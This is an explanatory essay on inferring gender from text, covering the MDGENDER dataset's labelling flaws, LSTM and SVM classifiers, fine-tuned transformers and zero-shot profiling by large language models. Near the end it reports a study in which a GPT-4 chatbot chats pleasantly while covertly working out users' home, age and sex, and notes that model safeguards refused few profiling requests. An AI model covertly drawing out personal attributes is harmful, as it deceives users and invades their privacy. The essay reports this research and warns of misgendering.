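The multitask model performs as if *k* were 44% on MDGENDER, 17% on LIGHT and 10% on ConvAI2. Real models don't divide sentences so neatly, but the calculation gives a sense of how much the rewriting helped. People making small talk rarely reveal a gender, even when playing a character who has one.

Even the dialogue sources are probably easier to classify than natural text in one respect, because a worker playing "an old woman" has a reason to mention grandchildren or knitting, while someone writing an ordinary message may discuss nothing connected with gender for pages. But natural text is often much longer than a line of chat, which gives a classifier more evidence. Researchers can't use the collection to measure the net effect of these differences, because it contains no natural writing by people who reported their own gender.

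Yelp comes closest, with a score of 69.5%, but its "correct" answers are guesses made by Subramanian and colleagues' predictor, on reviews that were easy for it to classify. The score therefore measures how often one program agrees with another, and any mistakes they share count as correct.

### What imbalance does to accuracy

Masculine paragraphs make up 10 million of the 12 million Wikipedia examples, so a program that always answers "masculine" is right about 83% of the time. Its average accuracy across the three classes is only 33.3%, because it scores 100% on masculine paragraphs and zero on the other two classes. Dinan and colleagues report this kind of average throughout.

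The multitask model averages 77.22% on Wikipedia, with 87.4% for masculine paragraphs, 86.65% for feminine and 55.2% for neutral. To compare it with the program that always answers "masculine", one has to convert this back into ordinary accuracy. If the test paragraphs have the same mix as the whole collection, the result is

(10 × 87.4 + 1 × 86.65 + 1 × 55.2) / 12 ≈ 84.7%

This score is less than two points better than answering "masculine" every time, but the model is far more useful because it correctly identifies most of the women.

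The errors also matter more when one class is so large. A 12.6% error rate on 10 million masculine paragraphs is about 1.3 million mistakes, more than the number of feminine paragraphs in the collection. If half of those mistakes were "feminine" answers, over 40% of the paragraphs the model called feminine would be about men.

About 74% of the examples in Image Chat are neutral, and the multitask model classified only a third of them correctly. The model's average accuracy across the three classes was 51.09%, but its accuracy over all examples would be about 37%, half of what a program would get by always predicting "neutral".

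### Wikipedia without gendered words or names

A classifier can label a biography "feminine" just because it contains the word "she". To find out whether anything else in the biographies revealed the subject's gender, Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on Wikipedia alone. In one version they masked explicitly gendered words, including pronouns, and in another they masked names as well. The last column gives an estimate of ordinary accuracy, calculated as above.

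| Text available to the classifier | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Average | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88.65% | 88.22% | 68.58% | 81.82% | 87% |
| No gendered words | 86.94% | 74.62% | 74.33% | 78.63% | 85% |
| No gendered words or names | 82.10% | 82.52% | 55.21% | 73.28% | 80% |
| None (always "masculine") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.33% | 83% |

Removing both kinds of cue lowered the classifier's average by only eight and a half points. This is the study's best evidence of the kind of statistical bias the researchers had in mind. The masking also removed the pronouns from which they had derived the labels, so the classifier had to rely on other words that correlate with the subject's gender, such as those for occupations and family life.

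The separate columns are harder to interpret. Accuracy on women fell by nearly 14 points without gendered words, then rose by eight when names were also removed, while accuracy on neutral pages moved the opposite way. The classifiers probably differed in how readily they assigned each label, since names are unlikely to make women harder to recognise. This is a reason to rely on the average.

Masking may also have left some explicit cues in the text. The word list in the released collection has 222 pairs, such as "countryman" and "countrywoman". If the masking list was similar, it would have missed "pregnant", which has no masculine counterpart and is unusually common in women's biographies.

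The test concerned only the people the biographies describe. The paragraphs' writers are unknown, and a man may well have written the article on a woman pilot. The researchers did not report a similar test for AS, so we can't tell from the study how much the 78.21% on MDGENDER depends on names and gendered words.

### Measuring bias and profiling authors

Dinan and colleagues treat above-chance accuracy as evidence of bias in the text. Someone building a tool to identify authors' gender wants the highest possible accuracy and regards the same wording as useful evidence about the author.

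The researchers used their multitask model to score about 65,000 Wikipedia biographies by how confidently it labelled their paragraphs as about a man. The average was 0.90 for men's biographies and 0.042 for women's. The women's average is equivalent to a femininity score of 0.958, which is higher than the men's masculinity score and might mean that biographies of women contain more gendered wording. In the biography of the actress Linda Darnell, the paragraph the model scored as most feminine mentions that she put her career on hold because of her husband.

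The researchers also used the model to steer a chatbot. They had it label 250,000 Reddit comments, put each label in front of its comment as a control word, and trained another model on the result. They could then choose a control word to get matching text. One reply began "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" when the speaker was set to feminine, and another was "You can do it bro!" when it was set to masculine. These replies sound like popular ideas of how women and men talk, as one would expect from labels based largely on characters.

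In a third use, the researchers ran the model on comments from an earlier dataset that were already labelled safe or offensive. Among the comments it assigned to a masculine or feminine speaker, it labelled 65.12% of the offensive ones "masculine", compared with 42.29% of the safe ones. The study did not compare these labels with the writers' real genders, so the percentages do not show that men write most offensive comments. If feminine characters in the training data are polite, the model may label a rude comment "masculine" because it is rude.

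The dataset card's listed uses include controlling bias in text generators, detecting bias in text and classifying offensive text, but not profiling authors. A researcher comparing two collections of biographies can tolerate some wrong answers if they are equally common in both, but a wrong answer about an author misgenders that person. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) warn that wider use of author profiling risks misclassifying people more often, and that it remains unclear who is affected by the mistakes.

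### What developers get when they download it

The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, leaves out the Wikipedia data in the paper's collection. It includes ConvAI2, LIGHT, OpenSubtitles and Yelp, but only with ABOUT labels that a classifier filled in. The dataset card reproduces the paper's table, which lists a million masculine and a million feminine Yelp reviews under AS, so a reader could expect to find those labels in the files. However, the loading script shows that the copy has speaker (AS) labels only in MDGENDER, which is called "new_data" on the site.

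| Part | What the label records | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Funpedia | Gender of the page's subject | 23,897 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Gender of the page's subject | 10,449 |
| Image Chat | Gender of the person in a photograph | 9,997 |
| ConvAI2 | A classifier's guess about the person discussed | 131,438 |
| LIGHT | A classifier's guess about the person discussed | 106,122 |
| OpenSubtitles | A classifier's guess about the person discussed | 351,036 |
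| Yelp | A classifier's guess about the person discussed | 2,577,862 |
| MDGENDER | The gender a worker tried to convey, for ABOUT, TO or AS | 2,345 |

The Yelp file is the most tempting for author profiling because it has over two and a half million reviews marked male or female. A review that praises a waitress would probably be labeled "female" even if a man wrote it. A classifier trained on this file could therefore reach high accuracy on the matching test file without being able to predict a reviewer's gender.

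The dataset also has smaller problems with its splits and gender codes. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists all 2,345 MDGENDER sentences as a training set, although the researchers collected them for testing. Anyone who trains on them can no longer use MDGENDER as an independent test. The script also mixes up the Image Chat files, so that "train" loads the 9,997 test captions and "validation" loads the 338,180 training captions. In Funpedia, the code 1 means female and 2 means male, but in the ConvAI2 file 1 means male. A developer who combined the two without converting the codes would put women from Funpedia and men from ConvAI2 in the same class.

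Dinan and colleagues' own release, on Facebook's ParlAI research platform, includes Wikipedia and is a better place to look for the original AS labels. Its page lists every source except OpenSubtitles, which it describes as still to come. The release also includes the multitask classifier, which gives a prediction for each of the three questions, so a user has to check which prediction they are reading.

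Models that other people train on the collection may be harder to interpret. *distilbert-base-uncased-md_gender_bias-saved* (thaile, 2023), shared on Hugging Face, is a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its name points to this collection, but it has no model card describing its data and purpose. It could predict the gender of a biography's subject, a guess about someone mentioned in a review, or any of the six MDGENDER labels. Six possible answers would suggest MDGENDER, and three would suggest one of the ABOUT files. Its output is not evidence about an author until someone establishes what it predicts.

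The same check applies to any other kind of network. An LSTM trained on Funpedia predicts the gender of the person in the biography, and one trained on the Yelp file predicts the gender that another classifier assigned to the person discussed. To predict an author's gender, an LSTM would need training text labeled with the gender of its author.

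## How an LSTM predicts gender, and how it compares with simpler models

An LSTM trained on texts labelled with their authors' gender can learn to turn a sequence of words into a probability that a woman wrote it. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this kind of network in 1997, and researchers often tried it on author gender in the late 2010s. On tweets, it usually did worse than older methods that count words and short runs of letters. Fine-tuned transformers have since replaced it, though they turn a vector representing the text into a probability in much the same way.

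### From a tweet to a list of vectors

A program first splits the text into tokens, mostly words, and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Bayot and Gonçalves (2018) describe a typical system of the period in *Multilingual Author Profiling using LSTMs*. They converted tweets to lower case and gave each word a vector of 300 numbers, using word2vec trained on Wikipedia articles. Word2vec starts with random numbers and adjusts them until each word's vector helps to predict the words near it.

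Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If a classifier learns from its training tweets that women use "boyfriend" more often than men do, it will tend to treat "fiancé" the same way, even if few of those tweets contain the word. The network took 64 tokens at a time, so the program padded shorter texts with blanks.

### What the network calculates at each word

An LSTM goes through the vectors in order and carries two sets of numbers forward. The cell state, *c*, serves as its long-term memory. The hidden state, *h*, feeds into the calculation for the next word and, at the end of the text, into the classifier. These are the calculations at word *t*:

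| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) |

Here xₜ is the word's vector and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word. Training sets the weights W, U and b. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The equations come from *LSTM* (2015), a comparison of several versions of the network, but omit the optional "peephole" connections that let the cell state also affect the gates.

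Each gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1. With a forget gate of 0.9, the cell keeps nine-tenths of its old value. The input gate controls how much new information, called the candidate, enters the cell, and the output gate controls how much of the cell's value passes to the hidden state. The original design had no forget gate, which Gers and colleagues added later, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

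A real network has many such units, each with its own gates. Bayot and Gonçalves used 32, so their LSTM layer had 4 × 32 × (300 + 32 + 1) = 42,624 weights.

### Three words worked through

A network with a single unit, and one number per word instead of 300, is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the text is "my boyfriend cooked" and its words have the values 0.5, 2 and −0.5. These values and the weights below are invented.

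- f = σ(0.5x + h + 1)
- i = σ(2x + h − 1)
- g = tanh(x + 0.5h)
- o = σ(x + h + 0.5)

In each line, h is the hidden state after the previous word. Both c and h start at zero.

| Word | x | f | i | g | o | New c | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| boyfriend | 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| cooked | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

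At "boyfriend", the input gate is 0.96, so almost all of the candidate enters the cell, whose value becomes 0.90 × 0.23 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 1.14. At "cooked", the input gate drops to 0.22 and the forget gate keeps 82% of the old value, so most of the effect of "boyfriend" remains at the end.

The last step turns the final hidden state into a probability. With an output weight of 3 and a bias of −0.5,

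p = σ(3 × 0.49 − 0.5) = σ(0.97) = 0.725

The network gives a 72.5% probability that the writer is a woman. The cut-off is 50%, so it predicts "female", and it would make the same prediction for a man writing about his boyfriend.

Word order affects the network's prediction. The same network gives 83% for "cooked boyfriend my", whereas a model that only counts words must give both word orders the same score.

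### Training

Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction is. Developers normally use cross-entropy loss, which was also used to train Dinan and colleagues' classifiers to give uncertain predictions for randomly labelled text. The loss is −log p if the label is "female" and −log(1 − p) if it is "male". For "my boyfriend cooked", the loss is 0.32 if a woman wrote the text and 1.29 if a man did. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes, reaching 4.6 when the model gives a 99% probability of "female" to a text labelled "male".

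The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a woman wrote the example, the slope of the loss with respect to the final score is p − 1 = 0.725 − 1 = −0.275. Multiplying this by the hidden state, 0.49, gives a slope of −0.13 for the output weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 3 to 3.013 and the bias from −0.5 to −0.4725. These two changes alone raise the probability for the same text from 72.5% to 73.2%. The program also works backwards through the gates to adjust all the other weights, and repeats the process over the whole training set, usually several times.

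A simple recurrent network has difficulty learning from words far back in a text, because each step backwards multiplies the slope by another factor, often well below 1. If the factor is 0.5, less than a millionth of the slope is left after 20 words, so the network learns almost nothing from the start of the text. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to solve this vanishing gradient problem. In an LSTM, the main factor along the cell state is the value of the forget gate. If that value stays at 0.99, about 37% of the slope is left after 100 words.

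### Reading in both directions, and attention

In a long text, the effect of an early word may fade before the LSTM reaches the end. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network, with its own weights, that reads the text backward. The program then joins the two networks' summaries, one ending at the last word and the other at the first, and passes them to the classifier.

Attention is another way to keep early words from fading. Instead of relying on the final hidden state, the network takes a weighted average of the vectors it produced along the way. It gives each vector vᵢ a score sᵢ, using weights learned in training, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

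aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The result is Σ aᵢvᵢ. If three vectors have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each.

### From many posts to one author

A single tweet gives little evidence of its author's gender, so most systems combine many. Bayot and Gonçalves took a majority vote over each user's tweets. In *Gender Prediction from Tweets*, Sezerer, Polatbilek and Tekir (2019) tried two other methods with a bidirectional network of gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units but simpler. For English, the network classified 62.6% of individual tweets correctly. One of the methods, averaging the network's predictions over 100 tweets, correctly identified the gender of 79.3% of users.

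If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 such tweets would be right for about 99% of users. The real figure is far lower because one person's tweets tend to be misleading in the same way. If a woman tweets mainly about football, the classifier may label most of her tweets as male, and adding more of them won't help much.

The second method combined the tweets using attention, which gave more weight to the more informative ones. This raised accuracy for English users from 79.3% to 81.79%. Sezerer and colleagues found that, without attention, the settings that classified single tweets most accurately were almost four points less accurate for users than those chosen for users. They suggest that the settings chosen for users did better because slight overfitting made the network emphasize a few distinctive tweets, much as attention does.

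### The 2018 competition

*Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018* (Rangel Pardo, Rosso and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 23 teams worked with the same Twitter users, so their results can be compared directly. The data included 100 tweets and ten images per user, but teams could submit predictions from text alone. The English data had 3,000 users for training and 1,900 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women, so always guessing the same gender would be 50% accurate.

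The organisers first labelled users' gender with a dictionary of names, leaving out ambiguous names. Annotators then checked each label against the user's photograph and profile. The scores therefore measure agreement with perceived gender, for people whose names are clearly associated with one gender.

Among the predictions from text alone, the best English result came from Saman Daneshvar and Diana Inkpen. Daneshvar (2019), in *User Modeling in Social Media*, explains how their system worked. It counted n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring items: one to three words, and three to five characters. "My boyfriend cooked" contains the word pairs "my boyfriend" and "boyfriend cooked", and character sequences such as "boyf". Each n-gram then got the weight

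(1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

where tf is how often the user wrote it, N is the number of users and df is the number of users who wrote it at least once. The first part keeps repetition from dominating, since ten uses count only 3.3 times as much as one. The second part reduces the weight of n-grams that nearly everyone uses.

For English, the system compressed these weights into 300 numbers per user with latent semantic analysis. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then classified each user as a man or a woman. Like the 2002 method of Koppel and colleagues, the SVM classifies by a weighted sum, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the two classes.

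The first two rows below are competition entries. The others are systems that Sezerer and colleagues tested on the same users the following year.

| System | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on n-grams | 82.21% | 82.00% | 80.90% |
| LSTM with majority vote | 77.16% | 68.73% | 67.60% |
| Recurrent network with averaging | 79.32% | 74.09% | 77.10% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 81.79% | 78.23% | 78.50% |
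| Recurrent network with attention and n-grams | 82.31% | 80.22% | 80.50% |

In English, the LSTM was about five percentage points less accurate than the SVM. It classified roughly 96 fewer of the 1,900 test users correctly, a gap too large to put down to chance. Bayot and Gonçalves called their entry "naive" and noted that many settings remained to explore, so their result doesn't show the best an LSTM could do.

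It also overfitted. Its accuracy fell from 85.13% on the training users to 77.16% on the test users for English, and from 81.80% to 67.60% for Arabic. Arabic had half as many training users. The researchers suspected that the Arabic word vectors also contributed, because they came from a Wikipedia about a twentieth the size of the English one. Many Arabic tweets are in dialect, which Wikipedia articles seldom use, so the vectors may also have been a poor match for the tweets.

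Attention closed most of the gap in English, and adding the n-grams that Daneshvar and Inkpen had used closed the rest. The combined system scored 82.31%, classifying only two more users correctly than the SVM did in its official result. When Sezerer and colleagues ran the SVM's published code, they got 81.52% rather than the official score. Both differences are too small to show that either system is better. The SVM still scored higher in Spanish and Arabic.

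### LSTMs and SVMs on more data

Neural networks often need more examples than simpler models, so the competition's 3,000 training users may have put them at a disadvantage. Daneshvar tested this with 22,220 Canadian Twitter users, 13,332 of them for training. Software had labelled the users' gender from their first names and profile photographs. These are the results on a validation set, which Daneshvar also used to decide when to stop training the networks.

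| Model | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVM on n-grams | 83.37% |
| Simple network without recurrence | 79.57% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 76.85% |
| Bidirectional LSTM with dropout | 72.59% |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM with dropout | 71.65% |

Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's connections during training to prevent overfitting. Here it lowered the LSTM's accuracy, and adding a second layer didn't help. The LSTMs took a few hours to run, compared with about two hours for the SVM and less than 12 minutes for the simple network.

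The comparison favoured the SVM in some respects. The SVM used all of a user's tweets, while the networks used only the first 2,644 words that were among the 10,000 most common. The LSTM also treated those words as one long sequence and learned its word vectors from scratch. Daneshvar suggested that pretrained vectors, larger networks or more data might change the ranking. But the LSTM also performed worse than the simple network, although both had the same word limit and learned their own vectors.

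In *Emotion Analysis of Social Media Bangla Text* (2024), the two methods were closer in accuracy, at 77.56% for an SVM and 76.41% for an LSTM. The LSTM had a recall of 95.22% and a precision of 78.15% for one class. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that about 75% of the texts belonged to that class, so always choosing it would have been almost as accurate as either method. They also imply that the LSTM recognised only about a fifth of the texts in the smaller class.

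LSTMs have sometimes outperformed simpler models. *PGST* (2020) presents a method for rewriting a sentence in the style of the other gender, and uses a classifier to test the results. A classifier that combined an LSTM with convolutional layers, which detect short patterns of words, scored 90% for Persian and 80% for English, higher than logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple method based on word frequencies) or a multilingual version of BERT. The comparison did not include an SVM on n-grams.

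### Why word order adds so little

An LSTM's main advantage over word counts is that it can use word order. Order matters a great deal in some tasks, such as classifying film reviews, where a model has to distinguish "not good, just long" from "good, not just long". But mentions of a boyfriend, a razor or a football team give much the same evidence about an author's gender when the words are shuffled, as does how often the author uses "the" or "I". These small differences in frequency add up over 100 tweets, and a simple count captures them.

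When word order matters, it often matters within two or three words. "My husband" and "your husband" suggest different things about the writer, but a model that counts word pairs can tell them apart. Even these short phrases may add little accuracy. In Daneshvar's tests on 1,800 English-speaking users, an SVM on single words was 79.11% accurate, and weighting the counts better added about two points. With the better weighting, an SVM on sequences of one to three words was 80.67% accurate, so the longer sequences seem to have added nothing. However, accuracy varied by several points between parts of the data, which could hide a small benefit.

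Moricz (2019), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms*, compared an LSTM with naive Bayes on far more data. Both models had to fill in a missing "he" or "she" using only the rest of a Swedish tweet. After training on 800,000 tweets, the LSTM was right 77% of the time and naive Bayes 75%. The pronoun refers to the person discussed, not the author, but the small difference suggests that word order has a limited effect on a closely related task, even with plenty of training examples.

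Another advantage of the SVM is its use of character n-grams, which capture parts of words, such as endings, as well as emoticons and spellings like "soooo" that a network with a fixed vocabulary may treat as unknown words. In Daneshvar's tests, character n-grams alone scored 81.33%, slightly more than word n-grams, and the two together scored 81.89%. N-grams may also make hand-picked features unnecessary. Daneshvar tried counting offensive expressions, on the theory that men swear more. Those counts alone gave 65.94% accuracy, but adding them to the n-grams didn't improve the result.

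The LSTM also had far more weights to fit, which makes overfitting more likely with only 3,000 labelled users. Bayot and Gonçalves's LSTM layer had more than 42,000 weights, while the SVM, after compression, had only 300 weights and a threshold to fit to the English users' labels.

An LSTM has an advantage when order carries most of the information, as with the letters of a name. *Predicting the Gender of Indonesian Names* (2017) reports that an LSTM reading names letter by letter scored 92.25%, compared with 85.28% for logistic regression on three-letter sequences. A name is too short to provide much frequency data.

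### Arabic and Turkish

Languages differ in how much their grammar reveals about a writer's gender. In Arabic, a woman who writes "I am happy" normally uses a feminine form of "happy". *Assessment of LSTM, ARABERT and Prompt-Based Learning for Gender Author Profiling* (Mansour Khoudja, Loukam and Belkredim, 2024) compared a two-layer LSTM with AraBERT, a version of BERT trained on Arabic. It used 80% of each collection of texts for training and the rest for testing.

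| Texts in the collection | LSTM | AraBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 55.7% | 84.6% |
| 5,000 | 68.0% | 91.8% |
| 7,500 | 72.3% | 92.6% |
| 10,000 | 78.5% | 92.4% |

These figures reflect grammar more than they reflect how men and women write. Of the 10,000 texts, 8,000 were film subtitles from a collection that pairs each sentence with a version in the other grammatical gender. In one pair, the sentence is "I'm going with you, Dad", and the two versions differ only in the ending of the word for "going". The label on each subtitle is therefore the gender of a fictional speaker. Another 1,000 texts were tweets from PAN 2018, most of which the researchers had rewritten from dialect into standard Arabic. Only the last 1,000, students' answers to a questionnaire, were unaltered writing by people who had reported their own gender.

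The LSTM probably did worse because it was trained from scratch. It treated the masculine and feminine forms of an Arabic word as separate items, and had to learn the gender of each from the training texts. An SVM on character n-grams might have easily learned the endings that mark gender, but the study didn't include one.

Turkish has no grammatical gender and uses one word for both "he" and "she", so a Turkish classifier has to rely on vocabulary and style. In 2019, Sezerer and colleagues published a labelled dataset of Turkish Twitter users and a study of neural networks on Turkish tweets.

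### Fine-tuned transformers

Transformers replaced LSTMs for this task after Google released BERT in 2018. BERT relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, so information doesn't have to pass through a long chain of steps. It first learns a great deal about language by predicting hidden words in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of texts labelled by gender. AraBERT scored 84.6% on the smallest Arabic collection, while the LSTM scored 78.5% on the largest, which shows how much the earlier training can help.

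A transformer's final step is almost the same as the LSTM's. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes it for classifiers that predict an applicant's gender from a letter. The transformer produces a vector *h* for a special marker that represents the whole text, and the classifier calculates σ(w·h), with weights *w* learned from the labels.

Long texts are still difficult because AraBERT, like the original BERT, accepts at most 512 tokens. A developer with years of someone's posts must split them up and combine the predictions, as with the tweets at PAN.

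Reported accuracy for fine-tuned transformers varies a good deal with the data. In *Text2Gender*, Thakur and Tickoo (2023) reached 86.32% with BERT on 681,284 blog entries. This is about ten points above the 76.1% that Argamon and colleagues reported for bloggers, but the scores are comparable only if no blogger's entries appear in both the training and test sets. In *Who Are You Behind the Screen?* (2025), RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, reached 74.40%, which is lower than the LSTM's score at PAN, though on different texts.

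Developers can fine-tune much larger models in a similar way. For the recommendation letters, the researchers used DistilBERT, which has about 66 million weights, and Llama 2, which has 7 billion. To fit Llama 2 on limited hardware, they left its original weights unchanged and trained only small additional sets of weights, called adapters.

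## How large language models infer gender without being trained to

A large language model can guess an author's gender without training on texts labelled for gender. A user can paste in a few posts and ask whether a man or a woman wrote them. By contrast, a developer has to train an SVM or fine-tune BERT on texts by thousands of labelled authors. In implicit personalisation, chatbots make the same kind of guess about their own users.

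### Asking instead of training

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. It answers by predicting the next token, as it would for any other text. Suppose a prompt ends with "The author is", and the model gives "female" a probability of 0.45 and "male" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. If those two words are the only options, the probability of "female" is 75%. Many prompts ask the model for reasons first, and its answer then depends on those reasons as well as on the posts.

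The ability comes from pre-training. People who mention their gender online also mention their jobs, families and hobbies, so a model that learns to predict the next word learns which of these tend to go together. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this knowledge in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by giving GPT-4 facts from American census records, such as a person's age, income, occupation and working hours, but none of the person's writing. GPT-4 predicted the person's sex almost as accurately as a classifier trained on about 100,000 such records.

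The same study compared GPT-4 with human labellers on time and cost, using 520 Reddit profiles. Two people took 112 hours to label the profiles for eight attributes, including sex, age and income, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 did the job in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or about four cents a profile. At that price, profiling a million people would cost about $38,000, or roughly $13,000 after price cuts announced soon afterwards. A trained SVM can process a million profiles for much less than GPT-4 can, but GPT-4 needs no training data for the task and can predict eight attributes as easily as one.

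The companies' safeguards blocked few of the profiling requests. Meta's models refused none, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. *Position* (2025), a paper on the priorities of privacy research, argues that language models have made this kind of profiling available to far more people, and found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with it.

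### The Reddit test

Staab and colleagues drew their 520 profiles from comments posted between 2012 and early 2016 in forums such as r/Mommit, r/beards and r/AskWomen, where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert investigator playing a guessing game and asked it to reason step by step before choosing "Male" or "Female".

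GPT-4 was the most accurate of nine models, matching 97.8% of the sex labels. Each label had a rating for how hard it had been to work out. These are the ratings for the 279 sex labels used in the test, which were the ones the researchers were at least "quite certain" about.

| What the labeller had to do | Sex labels |
|---|---|
| Read an explicit statement | 47 |
| Make a simple deduction | 179 |
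| Think it through | 50 |
| Search the web | 3 |

About 81% of the labels were therefore based on an explicit statement or a simple deduction. The guidelines' example of a simple deduction is a comment that begins "My wife and I". Most people who write this are men, but a woman married to a woman might write it too, and the labeller and GPT-4 could both take her for a man. One of the harder examples comes from a Swiss student who had to complete "obligatory RS" before university. RS is basic military training, which is compulsory in Switzerland only for men.

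The test also left out people who revealed little about themselves. The researchers assigned no sex label to 209 of the 520 profiles and excluded another 32 because they were too unsure of the label. GPT-4 was right about roughly 273 of the other 279, or 97.8%. If it had done no better than a coin toss on the 241 missing profiles, its accuracy on all 520 would have been about 76%. The test shows that GPT-4 could find the clues a careful human reader would find, and do it very cheaply, but not how well it does when there are no such clues.

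Staab and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on the PAN 2018 tweets, where it correctly classified 1,715 of 1,900 English-speaking users, or 90.2%, compared with 82.21% for the SVM that had done best from text alone. The comparison is not exact, because they could not get the official test set and used a sample of the training users instead. They checked for memorised text only in the Reddit comments, so GPT-4 may have seen some of these tweets in pre-training. Still, an eight-point lead is large for a competition in which the top three teams were within 1.2 points of one another.

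A chatbot can also draw out clues through conversation. In a simulation, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while working out the user's home, age and sex. Other copies played 20 invented users, with instructions not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time. In one published log, the user mentions clearing snow from a driveway, and the chatbot notes that in several cultures this is usually a man's job. The invented user was a man, but the same reasoning would have applied to a woman who mentioned clearing snow.

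### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2026 used real people's writing and self-reported gender. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly identified themselves, then used an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) to infer each person's gender from the rest. Its weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each gender weighted by the number of users, was 0.76, well above the score for always choosing the most common gender. The first 5% of a history contained most of the evidence.

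This test is harder than the Reddit one because it didn't depend on whether a labeller could work out the answer. The filter may have missed some indirect clues, such as a question about a husband's birthday.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure for Reddit in *GraphProfiler*. They used 93,591 comments by 208 people who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames, and tried to remove comments that directly stated either one. With a simple prompt like Staab and colleagues', GPT-4o correctly identified the sex of 195 of the 208 users (93.8%). Seven people had histories too long for the model to read at once, and the score seems to count them as failures. A more elaborate system that went over the comments repeatedly scored only 64.4%, mainly because it failed to finish many of the longest histories.

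The researchers' own system recorded which comments each guess relied on. It was less accurate, at 88.5%, but for a typical user it cited only 3.1% of the comments as evidence of sex. A few revealing comments may therefore matter more than the style of the rest.

Zero-shot guesses can also be no better than chance. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Llama 3.1 scored an F1 of 0.494 when asked to infer gender, compared with 0.495 for random guessing. A trained classifier reached 0.694 on the same task, so the texts did contain usable evidence. Earlier, *Language Models Model Us* had found that the older gpt-3.5-turbo could infer demographic facts about writers from their essays alone. The prompt, the model and the kind of text all seem to matter a good deal.

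None of these gender results comes from the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on authorship attribution (recognising who wrote a text) rather than profiling.

### Speeches in the European Parliament

Gender is much harder to infer from formal speeches. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) asked five models to infer the gender of members of the European Parliament from their speeches in debates. The researchers took the correct answers mainly from the pronouns in each member's Wikipedia article, which should be reliable for public figures. Men gave 59% of the 1,548 speeches in the test set. The last row gives the scores of a program that always answers "male".

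| Model | Accuracy | F1 for women | F1 for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60.01% | 37.16% | 70.68% |
| Mistral Large | 63.60% | 44.85% | 72.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.25% | 60.86% | 67.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.23% | 51.63% | 72.11% |
| GPT-4o | 61.02% | 59.93% | 62.05% |
| Always "male" | 59% | 0% | 74.2% |

The best model beat the majority baseline by about six points, but none of the five matched the baseline's F1 for men. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, classified 63.6% of the speeches correctly. Its F1 scores imply that it recognised about 83% of the men's speeches but only 36% of the women's, because it answered "male" most of the time.

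Llama 3.2 was skewed even further towards "male", mislabelling 71.13% of the women's speeches and 18.38% of the men's. At those rates, given 41 speeches by women and 59 by men, it would label about 23 as female, and only about 12 of those would be by women.

GPT-4o had the opposite tendency. Its scores imply that it recognised about 71% of the women and 54% of the men. It was less accurate than Mistral overall but better at telling women and men apart, as measured by AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. GPT-4o had the highest AUC of the five models, at 66.19%, compared with 58.50% for Mistral. A different cut-off between "male" and "female" might have made GPT-4o more accurate.

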